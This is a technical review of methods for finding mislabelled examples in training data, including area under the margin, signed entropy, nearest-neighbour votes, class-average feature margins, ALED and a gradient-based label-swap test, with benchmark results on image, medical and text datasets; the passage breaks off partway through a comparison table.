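At the start of training, p is 0.5 for every example. The mislabelled picture raises its own margin by 1 unit, and a correctly labelled bird with a similarity of 0.8 lowers it by 0.8, so two such birds outweigh the wrong label. Later, the network gives "bird" a probability of 95% for all of these pictures. Each correctly labelled bird now lowers the margin by only 2 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.08, while the mislabelled picture raises it by 2 × 0.95 = 1.9, so it would take 24 such birds to cancel the increase. The margin therefore stays low while the network is learning what birds look like, and rises once the network has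 little left to learn from the correctly labelled birds.

This also suggests that the method needs many similar examples with correct labels. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (2025) found that methods of this kind performed poorly when most of the data was unlabeled and the few labels were noisy.

### The area under the margin

Pleiss and colleagues summarise an example's history by averaging its logit margin over the T epochs of training:

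AUM(x, y) = (1/T) Σ M⁽ᵗ⁾(x, y), with the sum over epochs t = 1 to T.

AUM stands for "area under the margin", and a low value suggests a wrong label. Here are two invented examples, one with a wrong label and one that is hard to learn but has a correct label:

| Example | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | AUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | −2.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 | −0.75 |
| Hard, correct label | −1.0 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +2.0 | +0.75 |

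After the fourth epoch, both margins are positive, so flagging negative margins at that point would miss the wrong label. The averages have opposite signs because the margin was negative for three epochs with the wrong label and for only one with the correct label.

Averaging also removes some of the random variation between epochs. Pleiss and colleagues plotted the margins of one correctly labelled and one mislabelled picture. The two lines crossed several times during training, but their running averages stayed apart after the first few epochs. AUM ranked the training examples almost identically in networks of different depths and designs. The rank correlations were above 98%, compared with about 75% for the margin at a single epoch or the training loss. The ranking is therefore reproducible, although different networks could still make the same mistakes.

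Zero is not always a good cut-off for AUM. On CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, most pictures with a negative AUM were mislabelled. But on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, up to 40% of the correctly labelled pictures had a negative AUM.

### Threshold samples

To find a cut-off without any trusted labels, Pleiss and colleagues add examples that are certain to be mislabelled and see how they score. For a training set with N examples and c classes, the procedure is:

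1. Choose N/(c + 1) examples at random and give them the label of an invented class, c + 1. These are the threshold samples. The network gets an extra output for the invented class.
2. Train the network until the schedule first lowers the learning rate, recording every margin at each epoch.
3. Compute the AUM of every example, and take the 99th percentile of the threshold samples' values as the cut-off.
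4. Flag every other example whose AUM is at or below the cut-off.
5. Repeat the procedure with different threshold samples, to screen the examples that served as threshold samples the first time.

With 45,000 pictures in ten classes, this means about 4,091 threshold samples, which leaves an average of 4,091 pictures in each real class and makes the invented class as common as the others. About 41 threshold samples score above the cut-off, so if real wrong labels behave like threshold samples, the screen should catch about 99% of them. The procedure does not limit how many correct labels it flags.

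Assigning the threshold samples to an invented class guarantees that their labels are wrong. If the procedure gave them random labels from the existing classes, a bird mislabelled "dog" could be relabelled "bird", which is correct. Random labels would also add noise to the classes being checked. The network cannot learn a general rule that places the threshold samples in the invented class, so it can raise their margins only by memorising them.

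Training stops early because the AUM of a wrong label rises once the network memorises it. If the wrong label in the table kept its margin of +1.0 after epoch 4, its AUM would reach zero at epoch 7 and +0.42 by epoch 12. A high learning rate limits memorisation because the network keeps taking large steps and does not settle on a solution that fits every label. Pleiss and colleagues also used batches of 64 pictures instead of 256 on the smaller datasets, because the noisier steps reduced memorisation. Li and colleagues found that two related scores, the loss and the feature margin, could no longer distinguish wrong labels from right ones after 40 epochs.

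The first drop in the learning rate usually comes about halfway through training, so the two shortened runs together take about as much computation as one normal run.

### The experiments of 2020

Pleiss and colleagues first tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. They replaced 20 to 80% of the labels with wrong ones chosen uniformly at random and trained a small image network, ResNet-32. AUM generally had higher precision and recall than three other methods of finding wrong labels, and at high noise levels its precision and recall were both consistently at least 90%. The hardest cases were CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet with few wrong labels.

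Part of this difficulty is arithmetic. Suppose a screen catches every wrong label and also flags 10% of the correct ones. Its precision is 80/(80 + 2), or 98%, when 80% of the labels are wrong, but 20/(20 + 8), or 71%, when 20% are wrong.

They then removed the flagged pictures, trained a new network on the rest and measured its error on clean test data. For comparison, they also trained an "oracle" network on only the pictures whose labels they had not changed.

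| Dataset | Wrong labels | Test error, all data | Test error, flagged data removed | Test error, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 25.0% | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 43.3% | 12.5% | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 83.4% | 45.6% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 50.4% | 34.5% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 62.5% | 38.7% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% | 91.8% | 68.3% | 55.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 40% | 66.3% | 55.3% | 56.5% |

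The results after removal were the best of all the methods compared. Pleiss and colleagues say the method recovers oracle performance on CIFAR-10 at 20% and 40% noise, but this seems overstated given an error of 12.5% against the oracle's 9.7%. On CIFAR-100 the method did slightly better than the oracle at those noise levels. Pleiss and colleagues suggest this is because it also removed pictures that were ambiguous or mislabelled in the original dataset, which the oracle kept.

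The next tests added no label errors to the data. They used WebVision50, a set of about 100,000 pictures whose labels come from web searches, and Clothing100K, a similar set of clothing pictures.

| Dataset | Removed | Test error before | Test error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVision50 | 17.8% | 21.4% | 19.8% |
| Clothing100K | 16.7% | 35.8% | 33.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0% | 33.0% | 31.8% |
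| Tiny ImageNet | 19.9% | 49.3% | 48.6% |
| ImageNet | 2.7% | 24.2% | 24.4% |

The CIFAR-100 result is the most surprising, since the network improved when trained without 13% of a fairly clean training set. Removing random pictures always made it worse. When Pleiss and colleagues removed pictures in order of AUM, the error was lowest at about the amount the threshold samples had indicated. This is good evidence that the flagged pictures harmed training, but not that all their labels were wrong. The results for WebVision50, Clothing100K and ImageNet also come from single runs.

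Pleiss and colleagues were not surprised to find few errors in ImageNet, because it was carefully annotated. However, Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the validation labels they checked were wrong. If the training labels are wrong as often, a screen that flags 2.7% of them misses most of the errors. Pleiss and colleagues also noticed that the screen removed 10.7% of the full clothing dataset, which has a million pictures, but 16.7% of the smaller subset. They suggest that wrong labels may be harder to find in larger datasets because networks need more training to memorise them, but they leave the question open.

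### When the errors all go to one class

The method works less well on asymmetric noise. Pleiss and colleagues tested an extreme form in which each class has only one possible wrong label, so a mislabelled bird, for example, is always labelled "dog". Precision and recall were high with 20% wrong labels, but recall was poor with 30% and 40%. On CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, removing the flagged pictures reduced the test error only from 43.7% to 41.3%. The oracle's error was 10.8%, and a method with a noise-resistant loss function reached 16.0%.

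They explain the failure by comparing the wrong labels with the threshold samples. With 40% noise, a network that has learned how often each label occurs gives a typical bird a probability of 60% for "bird" and 40% for "dog". The margin is a difference between two logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a bird mislabeled "dog" has a margin of ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.4. A bird used as a threshold sample gets about 9% for the invented class and 55% for "bird", which gives a margin of −1.8. The wrong labels therefore have higher margins than most of the threshold samples, and the screen keeps them. With uniform noise at the same rate, each wrong class gets only about 4%, so the margin is −2.6 and the screen flags the label.

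In this calculation, a correctly labelled bird has a margin of +0.4, so the ranking is still right and only the cut-off is wrong. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that a different kind of threshold sample might help, but they expect such extreme noise to be rare in practice. Milder cases do occur, such as the memos labelled "letter" in the tobacco documents.

### AUM for boosted trees

Gradient-boosted decision trees are often used for tables of numbers and categories. Training adds trees in rounds to correct the errors of earlier ones, so one can record a margin after each round instead of each epoch. In *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024), Eisenbürger, Otten and colleagues averaged the margins over five rounds and flagged every example with a negative average, without using threshold samples.

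Boosted trees also memorise wrong labels gradually. On a dataset of dry beans with 10% wrong labels, the trees at first predicted the true class of most mislabelled beans. After about 60 rounds, they predicted the wrong label just as often.

Eisenbürger and colleagues measured detection accuracy, the share of all examples that the screen correctly classed as mislabelled or not. The last row of this table, added for comparison, shows the accuracy of a screen that flags nothing.

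| Dataset | 10% wrong labels | 20% wrong labels | 30% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 99.7% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Covertype (forests) | 80.9% | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Breast Cancer | 90.3% | 80.4% | 72.1% |
| Flagging nothing | 90% | 80% | 70% |

AUM was barely better than flagging nothing on the breast cancer data and clearly worse on the forest data with 10% wrong labels. The income results are hard to reconcile with the accuracy of the trees. Trained with 30% wrong labels, the trees predicted 86% of the clean test labels correctly, so one would expect them to contradict roughly 14% of the correct training labels, unless they fitted those labels much better than the test data. But with a detection accuracy of 98.5%, far fewer correct labels can have been flagged.

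Cleaning did not reliably improve the trees either. With 30% wrong labels, removing the flagged examples raised test accuracy from 90.4% to 91.3% on the breast cancer data, left it almost unchanged on the income data, and lowered it from 76.9% to 74.4% on the forest data. Only about 58% of the forest examples flagged in the first round after the warm-up were mislabelled. Eisenbürger and colleagues ran each experiment once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They recommend treating fewer examples than the estimated number of errors.

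### Signed entropy

*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* keeps the threshold samples but replaces the margin with the entropy of the network's prediction, −Σ p_k ln p_k. Entropy is zero when the network assigns all the probability to one class and highest when it assigns every class the same probability. The score sums the entropy over all epochs, with a positive sign when the predicted class matches the assigned label and a negative sign otherwise.

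Signed entropy weighs disagreements differently from AUM. Suppose the network gives a picture labelled "dog" a 98% probability of being a bird and 2% of being a dog. The signed entropy is −0.10 and the margin is −3.9. If the probabilities are 55% and 45% instead, the signed entropy is −0.69 and the margin is −0.2. Signed entropy therefore gives a confident contradiction less weight than a hesitant one, which seems backwards. In the paper's experiments, however, predictions for mislabelled images tended to stay uncertain throughout training, so their negative values added up.

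The paper compares screens by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On chest X-rays with labels taken from medical reports, F1 was 83.6% for signed entropy and 80.3% for AUM. On CIFAR-100N, which contains human labeling errors, it was 81.4% for signed entropy and 74.5% for AUM. F1 depends on the cut-off as well as the ranking. Signed entropy sets its cut-off at the average score of the threshold samples instead of the 99th percentile, so its advantage may not come entirely from the new score.

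The paper also recommends recording the whole training run, contrary to the advice of Pleiss and colleagues. On prostate biopsy images with 50% wrong labels, F1 was 81.9% with all 150 epochs and 76.1% with only the first 75. The two recommendations may be compatible because the methods use different measures. Once a network has memorised a wrong label, its prediction is confident and the entropy is close to zero, so later epochs add almost nothing to the sum. But the label's logit margin is large and positive, so each further epoch raises the AUM.

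Another option is to calibrate the model before computing a score, so that its probabilities match how often it is right (*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, 2025).

### Reading the whole sequence

An average discards the order of the values, so an example that the network learns and then forgets can have the same average as one that it learns late. To test whether the order matters, *Learning Discriminative Dynamics with Label Corruption for Noisy Label Detection* (2024) trained classifiers to recognise wrong labels in CIFAR-100. Classifiers given the full sequence of training signals consistently did better than those given only the average.

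Jia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Training Dynamics*, had already built a detector on this idea. They changed some of the labels in a nearly clean dataset, trained a network on it, and recorded the probability of each example's assigned label at every epoch. They then trained an LSTM, a neural network that reads sequences, to tell from these records which labels they had changed. The detector can screen another dataset once a network has been trained on that dataset. Jia and colleagues trained the detector on CIFAR-100 and report that it outperformed AUM and worked on other datasets without retraining, including pictures of birds and web-scraped pictures of clothing. Unlike a margin, the detector's input does not include the probabilities of the other classes, which keeps the detector small when there are hundreds of classes.

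A simpler method describes the shape of the sequence with a few numbers. Zhang, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images*, recorded the training loss of 10,788 retinal photographs over eight epochs. They computed six features from each sequence, including the average loss, the position of the largest drop, and the average loss before and after it. A clustering algorithm then divided the photographs into two groups, so the method needed no cut-off.

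Zhang and colleagues had flipped 648 of the labels, or 6%. The method found 488 of these (75%) and wrongly flagged 492 of the 10,140 correct labels (4.9%), so about half of the labels it flagged were wrong. Most of the mislabeled photographs it missed looked like the class they had been wrongly given. Some showed disease but were blurred or had only small lesions, and others showed no disease but had water spots or reflections. After the researchers corrected the flagged labels and retrained the network, its best test accuracy rose from 95.93% to 96.50%. The retrained network classified only eight more of the 1,400 test images correctly, which is too few to say much about the benefit.

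The network does not have to train on the examples being checked. In *Loss Knows Best*, Alwis, Chandra and colleagues (2026) trained a network on one set of surgical videos and saved a copy of it after each of 200 epochs. For each frame in other videos, they then averaged the loss over all 200 copies. The network never trained on those frames, so it could not memorise their labels, but the average still worked better than the final copy's loss. For frames given the wrong surgical phase, the AUROC was 0.92 with the average and 0.82 with the final copy. When they swapped two phases of an operation, it was 0.79 with the average and 0.45 with the final copy.

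The type of network mattered too. One that looked at each frame separately reached an AUROC of 0.98 for wrong phases but only 0.48 for swapped ones, because a single frame contains little information about the order of an operation. Alwis and colleagues caution that rare events and unclear images can also have high losses, so a person should review the flagged frames. Screening a whole dataset this way requires cross-validation, with a separate network and its own saved copies for each part of the data.

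## Measuring margins in a feature space or a finished model

AUM and similar scores require a record of every example's margin or loss during training, which often does not exist. A company that takes over a trained model, for example, may have only the final model, the training examples and their labels. It can still run the examples through a network and compare each example's label with the labels of nearby examples in the feature space. This works well as long as the network has not fitted the wrong labels.

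### The nearest-neighbour vote

The vote counts the labels of the k training examples whose features are closest to those of the example being checked. If the most common label differs from the example's own, the screen flags the example. Suppose a picture is labelled "dog", and of its ten nearest neighbours, seven are labelled "bird", two "dog" and one "cat". The most common label is "bird", so the screen flags the picture.

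Zhu, Dong and Liu (2021), in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*, use k = 10 neighbours and explain why k should be neither very small nor very large. If there are two classes, 40% of labels are wrong, and an example's five neighbours all share its true class, then most of the six labels, including the example's own, are correct 54% of the time. With 20 such neighbours, this rises to 83%. But a larger neighbourhood is also more likely to contain examples of another class. If five neighbours all share the example's true class 80% of the time, increasing k from 5 to 20 helps only if all 20 neighbours do so at least 53% of the time.

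To rank examples, one could use the share of neighbours that have the assigned label, but this share is also low where the neighbours disagree among themselves. Zhu and colleagues therefore divide it by the length of the vector of all the shares. In this example, adapted from theirs, all three pictures show dogs:

| Label | Neighbours labelled dog, bird, cat | Share with the same label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
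| dog | 60%, 40%, 0% | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| bird (wrong) | 60%, 40%, 0% | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| dog | 34%, 33%, 33% | 0.34 | 0.59 |

By the share alone, the third picture looks the most suspicious, although "dog" is the most common label around it. The score instead ranks the mislabeled picture as the most suspicious.

Zhu and colleagues took their features from a network trained on the same images without labels, so it could not have fitted the wrong labels. On a set of human labels for CIFAR-10, about 16% of which were wrong, the ranking method reached an F1 of 83.3%, compared with 55.9% for confident learning. On CIFAR-100N, the ranking method reached 74.7% and confident learning 64.6%.

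The choice of network strongly affects the results. With CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, F1 on the CIFAR-10 labels was 87.5%. With a network trained on the correct labels of CIFAR-100, it was only 60.2%, probably because that network had learned to separate a different set of classes. Detection can still work when some of a picture's neighbours belong to other classes. On CIFAR-100 with CLIP, F1 was 79.2% even though only about 20% of pictures had the same true class as all their neighbours.

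### The margin to class averages

An example's feature margin is its cosine to its own class average minus its highest cosine to any other class average. Suppose five pictures are labeled "dog". Four have the features (5, 0), and the fifth, which shows a bird, has the features (3, 4). The average for "bird" is (0, 5). The fifth picture has a cosine of 0.6 to the average of the other four and 0.8 to the bird average, so its margin is −0.2.

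If the "dog" average included the fifth picture, it would be (4.6, 0.8). The cosine would rise to 0.73 and the margin to −0.07, which would make the error harder to see. Leaving each example out of its own class average matters most in small classes, where one example shifts the average more.

Class averages take less computation than finding the nearest neighbours, and they are less sensitive to a few wrong labels close to the example. But if a class consists of two separate groups, its average lies between them, possibly where there are no examples. The neighbour vote can handle such a class because it uses only the closest examples.

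Fang and colleagues combine local and global evidence. For each example, they measure the share of its k nearest neighbours that have a different label, where k is the square root of the class size, and its distance from the nearest cluster centre. They then use a mixture of two Gaussians to divide the examples into two groups, and remove the group with more label disagreement between neighbours. Because the clustering ignores the labels, a bird labelled "dog" can lie at the centre of the bird cluster, so distance alone is weak evidence of an error.

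With 5% symmetric noise and a ResNet50 network, this method found 97% of the wrong labels on CIFAR-10 and 99% on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. But its precision was only 46% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on ImageNet-100. On the roughly 130,000 training images of ImageNet-100, it would remove about 25,000 correct labels along with 6,500 wrong ones.

### Adaptive Label Error Detection

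A class average also ignores how widely the examples of a class are spread. Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, take the spread into account by fitting a Gaussian distribution to each class. Their method, ALED, works on two classes at a time:

1. Run every image through the trained network and record the features just before the classifier, averaged over the positions in the image.
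2. Reduce these features, often more than a thousand numbers, to a few. One is the position along the line between the two class averages, and the others are positions along random directions.
3. Fit a Gaussian to each labelled class, using an estimator that relies on the most tightly grouped examples, so that wrong labels have little influence on it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with ten sets of random directions and average the resulting likelihoods.
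5. Flag an example if its features are more than twice as likely under the other class as under its own.

A one-dimensional example shows how the spread of each class affects the result. Let class A have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and class B a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3. A training example at 2.5 labeled B is closer to the mean of A, but because B is more spread out, the likelihood under A is only 0.26 times the likelihood under B, so ALED keeps the label. For an example at 1.0 with the same label, the ratio is 7.3 and ALED flags it.

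Chaudhry and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in four sets of medical images. They trained two kinds of network for a fixed number of epochs and kept the version with the best validation performance. These are the averages over three runs for DenseNet121, a network that had already been trained on other images:

| Images | Confident learning, recall | Confident learning, precision | ALED, recall | ALED, precision |
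|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 42.3% | 94.2% | 84.7% | 84.1% |
| Blood cells | 28.9% | 100% | 90.7% | 96.3% |
| Retinas | 14.2% | 25.5% | 46.9% | 32.2% |
| Breast scans | 0% | 0% | 7.4% | 28.6% |

ALED found two to three times as many wrong labels as confident learning on the chest X-rays and blood cells. It lost little precision on the blood cells and a moderate amount on the X-rays. Both methods nearly failed on the breast scans. That dataset has only 546 training images, so mislabeling 5% of them gives about 27 wrong labels, of which ALED found an average of two.

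ALED's advantage over confident learning comes largely from the cut-off. Chaudhry and colleagues note that confident learning often had a similar AUPRC, so it ranked the examples about as well but flagged too few of them. ALED is not very sensitive to its cut-off. In one test on the chest X-rays, raising the required likelihood ratio from 1 to 50 lowered recall only from 88% to 84%.

ALED did worse with networks trained from scratch. On the chest X-rays with DenseNet121, its recall was 90% but its precision fell to 57%, while confident learning had 67% recall and 96% precision. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that pretrained networks produce features closer to the Gaussian distributions the method assumes. In a separate test, removing the images ALED flagged reduced test errors by about a third.

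They argue that the features before the classifier remain useful because the last layers of a network overfit the most. Their experiments test this argument only weakly, since they trained the pretrained networks for at most 16 epochs and kept the version that did best on validation data. Longer training can change the features themselves.

### What fitting does to the features

Late in training, the features of examples with the same label often gather close to a single point, and the points for different labels move far apart. This is called neural collapse. *Memorization-Dilation* (Nguyen, Levie and colleagues, 2022) describes its ideal form, in which all examples with the same label have identical features. The cosine between any two class averages, measured from the overall average, is then −1/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes.

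If a network reaches this state on noisy labels, a bird labelled "dog" has the same features as the real dogs. Every example, whether its label is right or wrong, then has a cosine of 1 to the average of its labelled class and a margin of 1 + 1/(K − 1), which is 1.11 for ten classes. Its nearest neighbours all have the same label, so the vote doesn't detect any wrong labels.

Nguyen and colleagues observed this movement in a network trained on handwritten 0s and 1s with some wrong labels. The average position of the 1s mislabelled as 0 ended up close to that of the correctly labelled 0s. In their experiments, the more strongly a network memorised wrong labels, the more widely it spread the features of new pictures. Their mathematical model covers only two classes, but collapse also occurs with more.

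Li and colleagues measured how much of the signal is lost. They fine-tuned two pretrained image networks, the vision transformer ViT-S and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T, and saved copies during training. After 40 epochs, the networks predicted 99 to 100% of the wrong labels. The table gives the share of 5,000 training examples that each method flagged with ViT-S:

| Labels | Actually wrong | Feature margin below zero, epoch 2 | Epoch 40 | Neighbour vote, epoch 2 | Epoch 40 |
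|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | 8.3% | 9.1% | 0.4% | 9.0% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 39.4% | 39.2% | 2.9% | 45.0% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-100N | 41.3% | 42.7% | 1.1% | 50.8% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | 58.4% | 59.7% | 5.9% | 84.9% | 25.0% |

After two epochs, the feature margin flagged about the right number of examples. After 40 epochs, at most 7% of the wrongly labeled examples in CIFAR-10N "worst" and CIFAR-100N had a negative feature margin, and with ConvNeXt-T on CIFAR-10N practically none did.

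The neighbour vote flagged 84.9% of the examples in the last row because Li and colleagues used a stricter rule than Zhu and colleagues. Li and colleagues flagged an example whenever most of its ten neighbours had labels other than its own. When 58% of labels are wrong, this is usually true even of a correctly labelled example. A vote for the most common label would avoid the problem, because the wrong labels are spread over nine classes.

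Ranking examples by margin held up better than using zero as the cut-off. On CIFAR-10N "worst", the feature margin still had an AUROC of 0.84 with ViT-S and 0.79 with ConvNeXt-T after 40 epochs. Most wrong labels had positive margins by then, but their margins still tended to be smaller than those of correct labels. Checking the examples with the lowest margins would therefore find errors at a much better rate than chance, but checking only negative margins would miss nearly every error. The features had also become a poor guide to the correct label. For wrong labels, the nearest other class was the true class at most 8% of the time, which on CIFAR-10 was worse than guessing.

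### Gradient allocations and the label-swap test

To find labels that a network has already fitted, Li and colleagues use gradients instead of features. An example's gradient consists of one number per weight, which gives the direction and size of the change that would most quickly reduce the loss on that example. Their method has five steps:

1. For an example i with label y, compute the gradient g_i(y) for selected weights in the last four blocks of the network. In ViT-S, this covers about 2.95 million weights and biases.
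2. Take the absolute values and divide them by their sum. The result, q_i(y) = |g_i(y)| / ‖g_i(y)‖₁, is the gradient allocation. It gives each weight's share of the total change.
3. Average the allocations of all examples with label c to get a class average μ_c, leaving an example out of the average for its own class.
4. Compute the allocation margin, m_i(y) = cos(q_i(y), μ_y) − max cos(q_i(y), μ_c), with the maximum over all classes c other than y.
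5. Find the other class a_i whose average is closest to the allocation. Recompute the gradient as if a_i were the label, and flag the example if m_i(a_i) > m_i(y_i).

The last step, the label-swap test, needs no cut-off because it compares two values for the same example. a_i serves as a proposed correction.

In an invented example, a network has several classes, including "cat" and "dog", and one of its layers has two inputs and two outputs, and therefore four weights. The gradient for each weight is the activation of its input multiplied by the error signal at its output. Cat pictures activate the inputs with strengths 3 and 1, and dog pictures with strengths 1 and 3. The label "cat" produces error signals of size 3 and 1, and the label "dog" produces 1 and 3. The class averages are those of correctly labelled pictures.

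| Picture and label | Gradient sizes | Cosine to "cat" average | Cosine to "dog" average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat labelled "cat" | 9, 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Dog labelled "dog" | 1, 3, 3, 9 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Cat labelled "dog" | 3, 1, 9, 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Dog labelled "cat" | 3, 9, 1, 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A cat labelled "dog" fits both classes equally badly, so its allocation margin is 0. Changing the label to "cat" raises the margin to 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, so the test flags the example. A dog labelled "dog" starts with a margin of 0.64, which falls to 0 when the label changes to "cat", so the test does not flag it. A rule that flagged only negative margins would miss the mislabelled cat because its margin is 0.

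### Why normalising keeps the signal

When a network fits a label, its error signals shrink towards zero. If they become a thousand times smaller, the gradient of the cat labelled "dog" changes from 3, 1, 9, 3 to 0.003, 0.001, 0.009, 0.003. The loss and the size of the gradient now look like those of any well-fitted example. Dividing by the sum cancels the factor of a thousand, so the allocation is still 3/16, 1/16, 9/16 and 3/16.

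In a real network, training also changes the activations and the pattern of the errors, so some of the signal is lost. Li and colleagues argue that the activations in earlier blocks change less than the final features, and their results fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10N "worst" with ViT-S, the AUROC after 40 epochs was 0.919 with gradients from only the last block and 0.965 with gradients from four blocks. With only the classifier layer, the average AUROC across 11 sets of noisy labels fell from 0.957 after two epochs to 0.654 at the end of training.

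Without normalisation, the AUROC on CIFAR-10N "worst" dropped from 0.965 to 0.784. Keeping the signs of the gradients lowered it to 0.765, though the reason for this is less clear.

### Results on images

On CIFAR-10N "worst", the allocation margin had an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96 after 40 epochs. The loss, the size of the gradient and a related score called self-influence had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.76. These are the shares of wrong labels that each rule found:

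| Rule | CIFAR-10N worst, ViT-S | CIFAR-10N worst, ConvNeXt-T | CIFAR-100N, ViT-S | CIFAR-100N, ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction differs from label | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Feature margin below zero | 7% | 0% | 3% | 4% |
| Allocation margin below zero | 64% | 49% | 40% | 21% |
| Label-swap test | 72% | 61% | 45% | 31% |

Between 94 and 98% of the labels that the label-swap test flagged were wrong. But the test missed more than half of the wrong labels on CIFAR-100N, so a short list of flags from a finished model is not good evidence that the data are clean. Across 22 combinations of noisy labels and networks, the test had an average AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.888 for the feature margin, the next best score that used only the final model.

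The paper is a preliminary version, dated November 2026, and its results come from the team that devised the method. All the image networks were pretrained, and none used batch normalisation, a common component that makes an example's gradient depend on the rest of its batch. The results may not carry over to networks with batch normalisation or to networks trained from scratch.

### Comparison with confident learning

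To run confident learning, Li and colleagues trained four more ViT-S networks, each on three quarters of the data. Over the 11 sets of noisy labels, confident learning averaged an AUROC of 0.969 and the label-swap test averaged 0.958. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), but 11 comparisons are too few to show that the two methods are equally good.

The two methods' flags differed more than their rankings. On average, 94% of the labels flagged by the label-swap test were wrong, compared with 85% for confident learning. But on CIFAR-100N, confident learning found about 70% of the wrong labels and the label-swap test only 45%. Confident learning is therefore the better choice for someone who wants to find most of the errors and can check the flags by hand.

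On the full training set of 50,000 examples, the label-swap test takes 146 seconds and confident learning takes 23 minutes, so the test is about ten times faster. Li and colleagues report that it is about a hundred times faster, but their figure of 14 seconds for the test covers only 5,000 examples, while confident learning produces predictions for all 50,000.

The test did better than confident learning on asymmetric noise. To create this noise, Li and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in five CIFAR-10 classes to a fixed similar class, for example from truck to automobile, and did the same in every CIFAR-100 class.

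| Score (AUROC, ViT-S after 40 epochs) | CIFAR-10, 20.1% wrong | CIFAR-100, 39.9% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label-swap test | 0.992 | 0.935 |
| Feature margin | 0.956 | 0.796 |
| Confident learning | 0.919 | 0.691 |
| Loss | 0.809 | 0.590 |

Confident learning probably performs worse here because its networks also train on the noisy labels, so they give "automobile" a fairly high probability even for trucks outside their training data.

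### Weaker results on text

The method was much less accurate on text. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three language models to classify news articles, film reviews and pairs of sentences, with about 40% wrong labels. The label-swap test had an average AUROC of 0.723 over nine combinations of model and dataset. The other scores that used only the final model averaged 0.53 to 0.58, barely better than chance. For one model, RoBERTa, the test flagged fewer than 1% of the news articles, although 37% of the labels were wrong, so it found at most about 2% of the errors.

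The number of classes may be part of the reason. With two classes, changing the label reverses the gradient and changes its size, but leaves the proportions between the weights the same. Taking absolute values and normalising removes both changes, so the allocation is identical under the two labels. The test then only checks which class average the example resembles more. The four text results from two-class tasks have an average AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.76 for the other five, which come from tasks with three or four classes. Even 0.76 is far below the image results, so the number of classes can't be the whole explanation.

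### Simpler alternatives

Someone who has the final model, the training data and the original recipe can train a new copy for a short time and compute the scores before it fits the wrong labels. On CIFAR-10N "worst", the plain loss of ViT-S after two epochs had an AUROC of 0.980, compared with 0.965 for the label-swap test on the finished model. The early loss was also better in six of the other seven settings for which Li and colleagues report both. Training ViT-S for two epochs takes about a minute and a half, which is less time than running the label-swap test on the whole training set.

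The neighbour vote can also use features from a separate network that never saw the labels. Li and colleagues left this option out of their comparison because it uses information from outside the model being checked. On CIFAR-100N, the label-swap test's precision of 96% and recall of 45% correspond to an F1 of about 61%, while Zhu and colleagues reported 75% with features learned from the unlabelled pictures and 79% with CLIP. The comparison is rough because the networks and cut-offs differ, but it gives no reason to prefer the finished model when a good separate encoder is available.

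The label-swap test has a clearer advantage when the person checking the labels is not allowed to see the data. The data's owner can compute 2K + 4 numbers for each example, where K is the number of classes (24 numbers for ten classes), and send only those and a few totals for each class. Li and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the pictures from these numbers, and its reconstructions were no closer to the originals than the average picture of the class. They have not yet given a formal guarantee of privacy.

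## How accuracy depends on the kind of error

Most results so far come from researchers testing their own methods. They also chose the networks and settings for the competing methods, and those choices can change the outcome a great deal. For example, Zhu and colleagues reported an F1 27 points higher for their neighbour-based method than for confident learning on human labels for CIFAR-10. *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues, 2023) used the same pretrained network for both approaches and found a difference of only 0.3 points on a similar set of labels.

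### Two benchmarks

Srikanth and colleagues compared five detectors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. All five use CLIP, the network trained on pictures and their captions:

- Zero-shot CLIP ignores the training labels. It compares each picture with a short caption for every class and flags the picture if the best match differs from its label.
- The neighbour vote is the method of Zhu and colleagues.
- TracIn estimates how much training on an example reduces the loss on that same example. A high value suggests that few other examples support the label. TracIn only ranks examples, so the number to flag came from confident learning.
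- Confident learning uses networks whose weights were all fine-tuned on the noisy labels.
- SEMD, which Srikanth and colleagues devised themselves, applies confident learning to a linear classifier trained on CLIP's fixed features.

The table gives F1 in percent, first for CIFAR-10 and then for CIFAR-100. The last two rows are calculations added for comparison.

| Detector | Random class, 60% wrong | One fixed class, 30% wrong | Similar class, 10% wrong | Human errors, 17% / 40% wrong |
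|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 95.6 / 88.3 | 87.6 / 68.6 | 63.0 / 32.8 | 77.0 / 77.9 |
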